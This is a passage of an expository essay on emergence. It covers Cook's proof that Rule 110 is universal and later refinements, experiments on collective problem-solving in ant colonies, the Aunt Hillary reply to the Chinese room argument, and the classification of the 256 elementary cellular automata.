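A tag system has more than two letters, and each letter has its own word. At each step the system reads the first letter, deletes a fixed number of letters from the front and adds the first letter's word to the end. One of Cook's examples, from Liesbeth De Mol, deletes two letters at a time and has the words CY for A, A for C, and AAA for Y. Starting from four As, the tape runs AAAA, AACY, CYCY, CYA, AA. Starting from three, it runs AAA, ACY, YCY, YAAA, AAAAA. An even number n of As turns into n/2 of them, and an odd number turns into (3n + 1)/2. The system distinguishes odd from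 even without counting, because it reads only every second letter. If the number of As is even, it reads the C in each CY pair, and if the number is odd, it reads the Y.

John Cocke and Marvin Minsky published the first link in the chain in 1964. Like the counter machines in the argument about Life, their tag system represents the two halves of the Turing machine's tape as two numbers, each stored as a run of that many identical letters. Skipping letters divides the number and reveals the remainder, which gives the symbol that the Turing machine's head reads next.

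For the second link, Cook codes each letter as a string of 0s with a single 1, whose position identifies the letter. In De Mol's system A becomes 100, C becomes 010 and Y becomes 001. The list of productions starts with the coded words that A, C and Y add, in that order, followed by three empty productions. Suppose the tape is AA, or 100100. The cyclic system reads the first 1 at A's production, so it adds 010001, the code for CY. The next two symbols are 0s and add nothing. The system reads the 1 of the second A at an empty production, so that A is deleted without adding anything. After six steps the tape is 010001, or CY, which the tag system produces from AA in one step.

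The last link was the hardest. Rule 110 tends to settle into a repeating background, which researchers call the ether. Martínez, Adamatzky and McIntosh (2016), in *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110*, give its 14-cell unit as 11111000100110. If a whole row consists of copies of this unit, the next row is the same pattern moved four cells to the left. Gliders are disturbances in this background. Cook's construction mainly uses three kinds. One moves two cells to the right every three steps, another moves eight cells to the left every 30 steps, and the third stays where it is. Groups of them stand for the parts of the cyclic tag system:

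| Group of gliders | Movement | What it stands for or does |
|---|---|---|
| Tape data | None | The symbols now on the tape, with the first one at the right-hand end |
| Table data | Left | The productions, repeated for ever |
| Leader | Left, in front of each production | Tests the first symbol on the tape |
| Acceptor or rejector | Right | Converts the production that follows the leader, or deletes it |
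| Moving data | Left | A converted production on its way to the end of the tape |
| Ossifier | Right | Turns moving data into tape data |

A step of the cyclic tag system begins when a leader hits and destroys the rightmost symbol on the tape. If the symbol was a 1, the collision produces an acceptor, which travels through the production behind the leader and turns its table data into moving data. If the symbol was a 0, the collision produces a rejector, which wipes the production out. The acceptor or rejector disappears when it reaches the next leader and leaves that leader ready to test the next symbol. Meanwhile, the moving data passes through the tape, because these gliders re-form after they cross. When it meets the ossifiers beyond the tape's left end, they fix it in place as new symbols.

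A symbol on the tape consists of four stationary gliders, and a 1 differs from a 0 only in the width of one gap. Positions have to be exact, because whether two groups react properly depends on the remainder when the distance between them, measured in units of the background, is divided by 4 or by 6. To keep these remainders right after a rejection, the length of every production has to be a multiple of six. A programmer can always arrange this by adding five 0s after every symbol and five empty productions after every production. The system then carries out one step of the original program in every six steps. Cook recalls that the first design, from February 1994, could not have worked, because it required an odd number to equal an even one. Finding and fixing the problem took some weeks.

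A cellular automaton runs forever, whereas a Turing machine stops when it has finished. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives this as a reason why its proof, which needed machines that halt, could not use small Turing machines that simulate Rule 110. Cook's construction instead marks halting with a signal. If the Turing machine halts, the tag system stops adding to its tape, and an ossifier eventually hits a symbol that is still there. The collision produces a kind of glider that appears at no other time, and with it the sequence 01101001101000. By the same argument as for patterns that die out in Life, no program can tell in every case whether those 14 cells will ever appear in the row.

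Cook's proof has so many details that mistakes were likely. According to Wolfram Science, a few errors may remain, but the same methods should be able to repair them. When Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová programmed the construction for *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), they found that Cook's recipe fails if two empty productions occur in a row, and they fixed it by adding another type of leader. Richard (2008) developed a formal language for gliders and collisions and used it to give a separate proof that Rule 110 is universal, without Cook's long case-by-case arguments.

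### Infinite backgrounds and slow simulations

Rule 110 depends more on its starting pattern than Life does. Every step uses up a production and a leader, and every new symbol uses up ossifiers, so the row has to contain an endless supply of table data on the right and of ossifiers on the left. In *Complexity Analysis in Cyclic Tag System Emulated by Rule 110*, Ninagawa and Martínez (2018) ran a small cyclic tag system with a finite supply on a closed ring of 65,900 cells. As the supply ran down, they measured at each step how much a compression program could shorten the row. The row's complexity fell in stages, with a clear drop whenever an acceptor converted a production or a rejector erased one.

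Rendell's last machine in Life begins as a finite pattern on an empty grid and builds more tape as it runs. According to *Rule 110*, an article in Esolang, an encyclopedia of unusual programming languages, it is unknown whether Rule 110 can be universal from a finite start. The infinite supply does not contain any answers, though, because on each side it is one block repeated forever, and the block depends on the program but not on the input.

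The construction is also bulky. One of the examples by Martínez and colleagues has only two productions, 11 and 10, and starts with a single 1 on its tape. On a row of 56,240 cells, writing the seven symbols 1110111 takes 57,400 steps, or about 8,200 per symbol.

A more serious slowdown came from the first link in the chain, where Cocke and Minsky's tag system imitates a Turing machine. A Turing machine can write a number above a billion in 30 binary digits, but the tag system needs over a billion letters to represent the same stretch of tape, and has to work through all of them to imitate one step. The number of letters grows exponentially with the length of the tape. This seemed unavoidable, because a tag system passes along its tape with almost no memory. It can't keep track of which symbols are next to each other, so its code can represent the tape only by the number of letters. Someone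 could have accepted that Rule 110 was universal but objected that it was hopelessly slow at everything.

Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, showed that the exponential slowdown was avoidable. They left out the tag system and first turned the Turing machine into one whose tape is a loop and whose head moves only clockwise. When the original machine would move its head the other way, the new one makes a full lap and shifts every symbol along by one cell, which has the same effect.

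The cyclic tag system then has to change one particular symbol on the loop and leave the rest alone. To find that symbol, it marks off every second remaining candidate in each round, so 16 symbols are reduced to one after four rounds. A set of counter symbols, whose number is always a power of two, halves at the same rate and shows when to stop. *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* shows that a cyclic tag system can imitate t steps of a Turing machine in at most about t³ log t steps, apart from a constant factor. For t = 100, t³ log₂ t is roughly 6.6 million, while 2^100 has 31 digits.

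Cook calls the result surprising. Nobody had proved that the simulation had to be slow. People had assumed so because the only known method was slow. The false proofs that simple automata could not be universal had a similar flaw.

Neary and Woods used the faster simulation to prove that predicting the state of a Rule 110 row after t steps is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. If someone found a general way to use many processors at once to reach step t far sooner than by running all the steps, the same method would speed up every other problem in that class, which complexity theorists have long thought unlikely.

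### How much work the encoding may do

A sceptic could complain that Chapman's adding machine in Life needed an encoding harder than the sum itself. Cotler and colleagues address this complaint by requiring, for any claim of universality, that encoding and decoding be computationally simpler than the computation we credit to the system.

Let c be any state of a Turing machine, including its tape, and let T^n(c) be its state n steps later. Let E be the encoder, D the decoder and F one step of the automaton. The automaton imitates the Turing machine if, for every c and n, there is a suitable number of steps k such that

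D(F^k(E(c))) = T^n(c).

This equation is almost worthless without limits on D and E, as the paper shows with two trivial automata. One keeps a description of the Turing machine's starting state and adds a mark to a tally at every step. If its decoder counts 5,000 marks, it runs the Turing machine for 5,000 steps itself. The other automaton only shifts the whole row to the left. Its encoder has already written the Turing machine's entire future along the row, so each state in turn reaches the place where the decoder looks. The equation holds for both automata, although neither computes anything of interest.

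To exclude such cases, Cotler and colleagues limit how long the encoder and decoder may take. The limit may depend on how much tape the Turing machine is using, but not on how many steps it has run. An encoder that writes out an endless future fails because it never finishes. The decoder with the tally also fails, because a very long computation can end with a short tape, which gives the decoder little time. The formal definition accepts any computable limit, however large, so a system could satisfy it with a very slow encoding, and it therefore matters how much time Rule 110 actually needs.

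Cook had described the encoder, but nobody had specified when to read the row or how to decode it until Cotler and colleagues did. They found that encoding and decoding can be done in polynomial time, with memory proportional to the length of the tape. Rule 110 takes polynomial time to imitate each step of the universal Turing machine.

Their decoder does run Rule 110 for a while. Some symbols in the row are still moving data when decoding starts, so the decoder cuts off the incoming productions, lets the remaining symbols settle and then reads the tape from right to left. Running the automaton this way doesn't advance the tag system's computation, because the step that produced those symbols is already over and no further step can begin with the productions cut off. The decoder's work also depends only on the length of the tape, not on how many steps the computation has run.

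### Universal, but unable to reproduce

Cotler and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "universal". A cellular automaton is locally universal if it can run a universal Turing machine in a limited region that grows as the machine uses more tape. Rule 110 meets this definition, which allows a repeating background. An automaton is globally universal if it can imitate every other automaton with the same number of dimensions, over the whole infinite grid at once, using a block of its own cells to represent each cell of the other automaton. Life is universal in both senses.

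The global kind is strictly stronger. Some reversible automata, in which each state of the grid has exactly one predecessor, are locally universal, but a reversible automaton can't imitate even the rule that turns every cell white. If it starts from a repeating pattern that represents a grid with some black cells, it must eventually return to that pattern, because only finitely many patterns repeat in the same way and no two of them have the same successor. The imitated grid would then have black cells again, although under that rule it should stay white.

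The difference matters for self-replication. Von Neumann's self-copying machine of the 1940s contained a universal computer, and people believed that Life had self-replicating patterns before anyone had proved it, because Life was universal. It was natural to suppose that universality was always enough to produce self-replication, since every universal programming language has quines, programs that print their own source code.

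To test this idea, Cotler and colleagues set a minimum standard for self-replication. A pattern of limited size must go through at least two different states, and its copies, each going through the same states, must increase in number without limit. The standard is meant to rule out cases like dye spreading through water or a black patch that simply grows. Anything that could reasonably be called a universal self-replicator would meet it, though some simpler things do too.

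They then constructed a one-dimensional automaton that is locally universal but can't meet it. Each cell can hold a tape symbol, an arrow and the head of a Turing machine. A lone head on a fresh tape behaves exactly like a universal Turing machine, so the automaton can compute anything computable. When a head leaves a cell, it leaves an arrow there pointing the way it went. If a head has visited a cell to its left, that cell must have a right-pointing arrow, because the head last left it moving right. If a head is about to move left into a cell with a left-pointing arrow, another head has been there, and the rule makes the head that is about to move halt. The same applies on the right, with the directions reversed, and two heads that come next to each other also halt.

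The heads therefore can't use each other's tapes or exchange messages, and Cotler and colleagues call the system a "non-talking heads" automaton. A head can copy stretches of its own tape any number of times, but it can't make a second working head or take over an existing one. They prove that no starting pattern on any of the backgrounds they allow leads to self-replication. A quine doesn't help, because it prints a description of a program without making another machine to run it. They compare the automaton to a cell that can still make proteins from its DNA but can't reproduce.

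A single row of cells can support a universal self-replicator. The same paper constructs one by adapting von Neumann's machine so that all its copies stay within a strip at most 2,000 cells high, and then treating each column of the strip as one cell. Each of these cells has 29^2000 possible states. For Rule 110, whose cells have two states, the paper only conjectures that universal self-replicators exist.

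Self-replication doesn't require universality. Christopher Langton's loops are patterns of 86 cells that copy themselves in an eight-state automaton. They meet the standard for self-replication but are not universal computers. A globally universal automaton can always support universal self-replicators, however, because it can imitate, block by block, an automaton that has them.

A proof that a system is universal shows only that it can carry out any computation under a suitable encoding. To show that the system has other abilities, someone has to give a separate proof or build an example, as Dave Greene did when he completed a pattern in Life that copies all of itself.

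As a defender of universality could point out, the automaton with heads that don't communicate can still simulate Life, with Greene's pattern copying itself inside, because simulating Life is a computation. But all the copies are descriptions on one tape, which a single head updates one symbol at a time, so the row still has only one working head. This makes no difference for multiplication, because the product of two numbers is the same whether a simulated machine or a real one computes it. It does matter for making a second machine, because the simulation produces only a description of one. Anyone who answers a "nothing but" argument with Rule 110 therefore has to check that running the right computation is enough for the ability in dispute.

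## Ant colonies: collective problem-solving and its limits

An ant colony is probably the most familiar example of a whole that can do things its parts can't do alone. Its workers find short routes and carry home food far too heavy for any one of them, and no ant directs the others. Nobody has a complete list of rules for an ant like the short one for the Game of Life. Biologists have to work out what ants do by experiment, and their answers are partial and differ between species.

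### The double bridge

Much of this coordination is stigmergy, in which animals coordinate through marks they leave in their surroundings. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term to describe termite behaviour. In *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999) describe how the termites he observed start a nest by dropping pellets of earth at random. Where enough pellets happen to land close together, the heap prompts passing termites to add more, and pillars and arches grow from it. Many ants similarly leave a pheromone, a scent chemical, on the ground as they walk, and other ants tend to follow the stronger scent.

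Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and colleagues in Brussels tested the effects of this habit. They connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by a bridge with two branches of equal length. At first the ants used both branches about equally. After some minutes of fluctuation, most of the traffic was on one branch, and chance determined which.

A short formula fits these results. If A ants have already crossed by one branch and B by the other, the next ant takes the first branch with probability

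P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n).

The parameter k controls how many crossings it takes before the trail has much influence, and n controls how sharply ants respond to a difference in scent. Simulations matched the real ants when k was about 20 and n was about 2. With those values, after 30 crossings on one branch and 10 on the other, the probability that the next ant takes the busier branch is 50² / (50² + 30²) = 2500/3400, or about 0.74. The last column of the table gives the probabilities for n = 1, to show the exponent's effect.

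| Earlier crossings, A and B | P(A) with n = 2 | P(A) with n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 30 and 10 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 300 and 100 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The first ant's choice hardly matters. In the last two rows, the busier branch has carried three quarters of the traffic. With n = 1, the next ant's probability of choosing that branch is always below its share of the traffic, so the lead tends to shrink. With n = 2 and enough traffic, the probability exceeds the share, so the lead grows until nearly every ant takes that branch. The formula assumes that scent builds up in proportion to the number of crossings and that none evaporates, which is plausible for an experiment of about an hour.

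Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, reported experiments in which the branches differed in length. In one version, described in Pour la Science (2000), one route was twice as long as the other, and most of the ants soon took the shorter one.

This happens without any ant comparing the two lengths. Suppose that ten ants set out along each branch together. The ten on the short branch reach the food first, and when they turn for home, the short branch is the only one with a trail at that end. By the formula, each of them returns along it with a probability of about 30² / (30² + 20²), or 0.69. Their second crossing strengthens the short trail before the other ten get back to the nest, so the next ants to leave also favour it, and this feedback enlarges its early lead. Dorigo and colleagues caution that these experiments took place in tightly controlled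 conditions, and that nobody had formally proved that ants using pheromone trails find the shortest path in general.

### Colonies that get stuck

The feedback amplifies whichever choice came first, even a bad one. In a 1997 review, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues describe how a colony offered only a long branch stays on it when experimenters later add a shorter one, because the trail on the long branch is already too strong. With 300 crossings on the old branch and none on the new one, the formula gives the next ant a chance of 20² / (20² + 320²), or about 1 in 260, of taking the shorter branch.

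The black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, does better. An ant of this species that is halfway along the long branch, walking almost at right angles to the direction it needs, often makes a U-turn because it remembers roughly where the nest or the food is. Without the individual ants' memory, the trail would have left the colony stuck.

Dorigo and colleagues met the same problem when they turned trail-laying into a computer method. Their simulated ants search for good solutions to problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, and leave numbers instead of scent. The researchers made the numbers fade so that early choices would gradually lose their influence. They also gave the ants a memory of their own past moves and made the amount of "scent" depend on how good a solution was, which only some real ants do.

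Army ants can die by following their own trail. They are nearly blind and rely heavily on scent to stay together. If a group loses touch with the main column, the ants at its front may come across the trail of the ants at its rear and follow that. The group then forms a ring, known as an ant mill, and every lap strengthens the scent. The ants can go on circling until they die of exhaustion. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a mill about 370 metres round, in which each ant took about two and a half hours to complete a lap. The same trail-following leads the ants to prey on a successful raid. Anyone who cites the double bridge as proof that local rules add up to intelligence should also mention the mill.

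### Carrying a load through a labyrinth

Recent experiments have mostly used the longhorn crazy ant, which is about 3 mm long and whose workers carry large items home together. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* (2020), Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues scattered cubes at random over a 70 by 50 cm board and gave the ants a silicone ring, 2 cm across, that smelled of cat food. A single ant could slip between neighbouring cubes, but the ring often could not. An ant that knows a good way home for itself may therefore pull the load into a dead end.

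The ants had eight minutes to get the ring across the board, which took them less than a minute and a half when the board was empty. They solved some labyrinths in which the cubes put 55% of the board out of the ring's reach. At about 60%, most random arrangements have no route through.

To judge how impressive this was, Gelblum and colleagues compared the ants with a simulated ring that slides towards the nest with random jolts, like a ball in a pinball machine. The simulated ring did as well as the ants when the cubes were sparse. When cubes joined up into larger traps, the ants did much better, and the gap widened as the number of cubes grew, until the labyrinths became too dense for either. Simulated rings that changed their motion after getting stuck still did worse than the ants, so reacting to the wall in front of the load was not enough to explain the difference.

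The ants' advantage came from workers that were not carrying anything. While the ring was stuck, these ants spread out to about 10 cm around it. Now and then one of them took hold and pulled in the direction it had come from, and a single newcomer can steer the whole team for up to 10 cm. When Gelblum and colleagues gave their simulated ring a sensing range of 10 cm, it almost matched the ants. A shorter range made it perform worse, and a longer one didn't help. The ants also escaped traps efficiently only when the traps were no deeper than about 10 cm. The same paper proves mathematically that whenever a random labyrinth has a solution, sensing a logarithmically small distance is enough for an enormous gain in speed, which explains why such a short range helps so much.

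### Clearing the road for a load they have never met

In the wild, crazy ants carrying a big load often have to cross gravel, and some of their nestmates remove pebbles from the route ahead. This looks like foresight. In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) investigated whether any foresight was involved and, if so, whose it was.

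The researchers replaced the gravel with beads 1.5 mm wide and pinned the food down so that it could only turn. Over 25 experiments, they recorded 292 cleared beads. The ants mostly took beads about 4 cm from the food, on the side towards the nest, and dropped them about 5 cm away, off the route. In a separate test, the ants had to take a large load through a narrow corridor. The median time was 12.8 seconds when the corridor was empty and 182.3 seconds when it was full of beads, because the load couldn't pass until the ants had removed most of them. For an ant carrying a crumb, the beads changed the time by about one second.

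The ants also cleared beads mostly when this was useful. They removed 259 beads in four experiments with one large piece of food, but only 12 in six experiments with the same food in crumbs, which each ant can carry alone.

An ant can help clear a path for a load without first inspecting the load and realising that it is too big to go over gravel. In one experiment that Fonio and colleagues followed in detail, only 8 of the 18 ants that cleared beads had touched the load. The researchers also checked 155 encounters between an ant and a bead for scent marks, and the person looking for the marks did not know how each encounter had ended. Of the ants that removed the bead, 97.2% had met a mark that another ant had laid within 2 cm of it in the previous two seconds. The number of other ants they had bumped into made no difference.

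This explains the difference between large food and crumbs. About 77% of the ants returning from a large load laid a trail, compared with about 24% of those returning from crumbs, and the large load drew far more ants. The marks also lie along the route the load will take to the nest, so an ant that removes beads near them will usually be clearing the load's path.

These are correlations, because the researchers watched for marks and did not lay any themselves. Their best further evidence came from tuna oil, which excites crazy ants so much that nearly 90% of arrivals laid trails. Some ants cleared beads even though there was nothing to carry. Fonio and colleagues conclude that individual ants do not represent the goal of the clearing, and that the goal-directedness belongs to the group. The tuna oil also shows that the colony's foresight is limited, since it clears a path for a heavy load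 whenever there are enough scent marks, whether or not a load exists.

However, an ant's behaviour is a little more complex than "smell a mark, move a bead". About a quarter of the ants that cleared a bead went on to clear more without needing a fresh mark each time. One ant moved 64 in succession. Another cleared 17 beads on one side of the load, switched to a different side, and later went back for one more bead on the first side, which made the researchers wonder whether it remembered the place.

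### The piano movers' puzzle

A good test of whether a group is cleverer than its members would give both the same problem, but this is usually impossible. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, found a problem that works for single ants, groups of ants, single people and groups of people. The solver has to move a large T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after a particular series of turns, and the obvious first move is wrong.

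According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The researchers scaled the T-shaped load and the chambers to suit. Some human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses, so that they could communicate only by pulling on the load, much as the ants do.

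Marco Giancotti gives approximate success rates in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. The ant rates are based on whether ants ever solved the puzzle, while the human rates are based on whether people solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, so the two are not directly comparable.

| Solver | Approximate success |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few succeeded |
| About 7 ants | About half |
| About 80 ants | All, given enough tries |
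| One person | 60% in under 13 attempts |
| A group of people, silent | 17% in under 13 attempts |
| A group of people, talking | 75% in under 13 attempts |

Ants did much better in larger groups. Among people, silent groups did much worse than individuals and talking groups did slightly better. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that a talking group did about as well as its average member and worse than its best one. On average, people still beat ants, and only the best ant groups' results overlapped with the worst human results. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the laboratory, told Nautilus that one person finds the puzzle easier than a big group of ants does.

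Dreyer and colleagues closely reproduced the ants' results with simulated ants that follow a simple rule. A new arrival pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way its part of the load is already moving. This second tendency is stronger in larger groups. The simulated ants have no map of the chambers.

A large group does better under this rule because it is hard to deflect. With seven ants, the load moves erratically and keeps returning to the same dead ends. With 80, one ant's change of direction has little effect, so when the load hits a wall it slides along until it reaches an opening. The direction of travel acts as a short-term memory that no ant has to hold. Occasionally the load drifts off the wall and strikes it somewhere else, which keeps the group from repeating the same loop. People who did not speak also followed the direction in which the load was moving,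 but they started with the most obvious move, apparently because each person expected the others to choose it, and that move fails in this puzzle.

A group of ants that is hard to deflect could also be slow to follow an ant with new information. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small robot tugged on the load like a newly arrived ant that knows the way. The ants responded to the robot most at a critical group size, around the point where their pulling changes from disordered to ordered.

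Popular Science describes a later study from Feinerman's laboratory in which ant groups of nearly every size solved the easy mazes, but large groups did better on the hard ones. Feinerman compared the ants, which appeared to use the same rules for every maze, with simulations that designers had to adjust for each one. The researchers still advised against thinking of the colony as a true "hive mind".

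### Hofstadter's talking colony

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* goes much further than any of these experiments. In one of its dialogues, an anteater is friends with an ant colony called Aunt Hillary. The anteater talks to the colony by drawing trails in damp ground with a stick. The ants follow these trails and form new ones without knowing that a conversation is going on, and the anteater reads the changing pattern as Aunt Hillary's reply. In the story, ants group into teams and teams into larger teams, and the activity of the largest ones makes up Aunt Hillary's thoughts.

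People now use the story against the claim that a language model cannot understand anything because it only manipulates symbols. Causal Map's *The Chinese Room, the Stochastic Parrot and the Anthill* (2026) applies it to Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Because the man still understands none of it, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Causal Map replies that Searle looks for understanding in the wrong place. Asking the man whether he understands Chinese is like asking a single ant about Aunt Hillary's conversation. On this view, if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, and a language model could likewise understand as a whole even though none of its steps does.

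Searle replied that even if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the room can respond, as Causal Map does, that the rules he carries out might give rise to a second mind distinct from his own. Many people find that hard to believe, and nothing about ants will persuade them, because the two sides disagree about whether organisation alone is enough for a mind.

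Hofstadter's Aunt Hillary is a thought experiment. Biologists have observed trails that settle on short routes and ants that clear a path for a load they have never touched, but nobody has held a conversation with a colony. The colony is intelligent because Hofstadter wrote it that way, so the story can't be an existence proof. It can still help readers imagine a whole that understands though none of its parts do, and so show that "no part understands" does not by itself imply "the whole does not understand".

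Causal Map also gives a real example, as Turner does with atoms. None of Searle's neurons understood English, but he wrote philosophy papers in it. Searle could accept this because he thought that brains produce understanding through their particular biology, and that copying their organisation in another material might not be enough. The Aunt Hillary story assumes without argument that he was wrong about this.

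The ant colony example is also a poor reply to Bender and Koller, who object that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things its words refer to. Ants smell, touch and carry the things around them, so a colony has plenty of contact with the world.

The cleared path is probably the closest the experiments come to Aunt Hillary. A clearing ant that had never been near the load wouldn't know what the work was for, yet the group's work suits the load. This refutes the claim that a group can't act appropriately on a fact unless its members know that fact. Clearing a path in this way is still far from understanding a sentence.

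### How simple is an ant?

The slogan "ants are simple, colonies are clever" understates what individual ants can do. An ant has a brain. *Lasius niger* remembers directions, and weaver ants combine visual, magnetic and chemical cues to find their way, as Carlesso, Stewardson and colleagues (2024) note in *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants*. Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, that collective motion gets a load past scattered rocks and towards the nest, but that a group relying on it alone would get stuck in cul-de-sacs. Individual ants that know a way round then free the group.

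Ant species don't all follow the same rule when carrying things together. Carlesso and colleagues tied a dead grasshopper to a fixed point with a thin string and watched weaver ants try to haul it home. Crazy ants in this situation swing steadily from side to side, and larger groups swing further, because a few informed ants steer while the rest keep the load going. The weaver ants' movements were irregular and became smaller in larger groups, as one would expect if each ant had its own rough idea of the way home and the group averaged them. *Heuristic rules for cooperative transport in wood ant nest maintenance* (2026) reports that when a second wood ant joins in moving a stick, it holds on for longer if the stick moves in its direction after it starts pulling. The direction the stick was moving before the second ant joined makes no difference.

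The claim that "it is only ants following simple rules" is not quite true of real colonies, so the simulations are a clearer counterexample. Each simulated ant on the double bridge follows only the formula, and the simulated colony still settles on a branch as real ones do. The simulated ants carrying the T use only the rule about pulling and following, yet large groups of them solve a puzzle that most single ants fail to solve. Anyone can check what each simulated ant does, just as they can check each cell in a cellular automaton. The comparison of one, seven and 80 real ants is also the kind of evidence for a new collective ability that *Cognitive Cells* called for.

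Bonabeau and colleagues point out that self-organisation, the process by which local interactions produce large-scale patterns, is not useful in itself. Natural selection has adjusted details such as how quickly a scent evaporates and how strongly ants respond to it. If a scent evaporates quickly, it takes more ants to maintain a trail, so the best evaporation rate depends on the size of the colony. Termites building with scented pellets need a minimum number of workers for the same reason, because with too few the scent disappears before the next termite arrives and no pillar forms. Rendell designed the multiplier in Life and no one designed ants, but both are working arrangements selected from a great many that don't work. A colony's feats are evidence of what local rules can achieve after millions of years of selection, and they tell us little about local rules in general.

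These feats are also narrow. CORDIS lists the main puzzles in Feinerman's project as a choice between two routes, the labyrinth, the pebbles and the piano movers' T, and all of them involve getting a load home. None of the studies shows that a colony is computationally universal or that its behaviour is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and more complex structures with no fixed limit. A trail's structure forms as ants walk on it, whereas a trained model has absorbed much of its structure from data, so a colony's success in a bridge experiment is a poor guide to what such a model has learned.

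## What most rules and most starting patterns do

People talk about the Game of Life and Rule 110 because they do something remarkable, so they are a poor sample of simple systems in general. There are only 256 elementary rules, and researchers have looked at every one, so nobody has to rely on a sample of those.

### The 256 elementary rules

Many of the 256 rules are the same except for a swap of left and right, black and white, or both. Rule 110's patterns grow to the left. Swapping left and right in its table gives Rule 124, whose patterns are mirror images that grow to the right. Swapping black and white instead gives Rule 137, and making both swaps gives Rule 193. Anything proved about one of these four rules holds for the others after the corresponding swap.

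Some rules have fewer than three such partners, so there are more than 256/4 = 64 groups. The mirror swap leaves 64 rules unchanged, the colour swap leaves 16 unchanged, and applying both swaps together also leaves 16 unchanged. Burnside's lemma, a standard counting formula, then gives (256 + 64 + 16 + 16)/4 = 88 groups. *Irreducible Rules and Equivalence Classes of One-dimensional Cellular Automata* (2025) confirms this figure and shows that looser definitions of "the same rule" reduce it further, in one case to 76.

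In the 1980s Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes by what they usually do from a random start. *A Note on Elementary Cellular Automata Classification* (Martínez, 2013) lists the class of each group. The last column below adds up the rules in those groups.

| Class | Usual behaviour from a random start | Example | Groups (of 88) | Rules (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The whole row becomes uniform | Rule 32 | 8 | 24 |
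| II | The row freezes or repeats a short cycle | Rule 10 | 65 | 192 |
| III | The row stays irregular | Rule 30 | 11 | 26 |
| IV | Localised structures travel and collide | Rule 110 | 4 | 14 |

About 84% of the rules therefore end in uniformity or repetition, and only about 5% are in Rule 110's class.

Wolfram sorted the rules by eye. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2024), in *Classification of Cellular Automata based on the Hamming distance*, tried to sort them by measurement instead. They ran each rule on a ring of 100 cells, changed one cell after a few steps, and counted over time how many cells differed from the unchanged run. The difference disappears in class I, stays constant or repeats in class II, and fluctuates irregularly in class III. In class IV it fluctuates irregularly for a while and then settles.

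Their results matched Wolfram's classes except for two rules. They would move Rule 106 from class IV to class III and, because of one run in 100, Rule 73 from class II to class IV. Karel Culik and Sheng Yu proved in 1988 that the class of a cellular automaton is in general undecidable, so no method can settle all such disputes.

The only elementary rules proved universal are Rule 110 and its three partners. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes Rule 54 as "proven to be Turing-complete", but this seems to be a mistake, perhaps a slip for Rule 110. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, lists Rule 54 as conjectured to be universal but not proven. It also gives a formula for every row that Rule 54 produces from a single black cell, so the pattern from that start is fully known.

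The count of one universal group in 88 is a minimum, because universality is very hard to prove. Martínez, Seck-Tuoh-Mora and Zenil (2012), in *Wolfram's Classification and Computation in Cellular Automata Classes III and IV*, quote Wolfram's suspicion that every class IV automaton is universal. They also see no reason in principle why class III automata could not be universal, although chaotic behaviour may make these automata too hard to program.

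Dull rules can also be universal in combination. Complexity Digest's *Rule Primality, Minimal Generating Sets and Turing-Universality in the Causal Decomposition* (2018) reports Jürgen Riedel and Hector Zenil's finding that Rules 51 and 118 together can imitate Rule 110. Both rules are in class II, and Rule 51 only flips every cell. The combination works because flipping every cell after applying Rule 118 changes its binary table from 01110110 to 10001001, which is Rule 137, and Rule 137 is Rule 110 with the colours swapped. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026), three trivial rules that alternate from cell to cell along the row also imitate Rule 110. So the proportion of rules that can compute depends partly on whether we count them individually or in combination.

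In *Computing Functions Through the Orbits of Dynamical Systems*, Castronuovo, Dennunzio and Margara (2026) settled the more modest question of whether, for each elementary rule, some starting row makes all 2^8 = 256 logical functions of three variables appear in a single run. Some starting cells hold the variables x, y and z, and the others hold fixed 0s and 1s. Each later cell then holds a logical function of the variables, such as "x and not z".

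For 15 of the 88 groups, the answer is no for simple algebraic reasons. Rule 90, for example, makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Repeating this only adds bits and keeps the remainder after division by 2, which never produces "x and y". Rule 90 is in class III, so a rule can look chaotic and still be unable to produce one of the simplest logical functions.

Of the remaining 73 groups, 32 can produce all 256 functions and 41 can't. Rule 156, which is in class II, can produce all functions of three variables but not all functions of four. Rule 30 can produce all functions of up to five variables, and there are more than four billion functions of exactly five. This differs from Turing universality because the starting row stays the same for every function and nobody supplies a program. Castronuovo and colleagues also checked the failures, so 32 out of 88 is a real success rate.

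### What Life leaves behind

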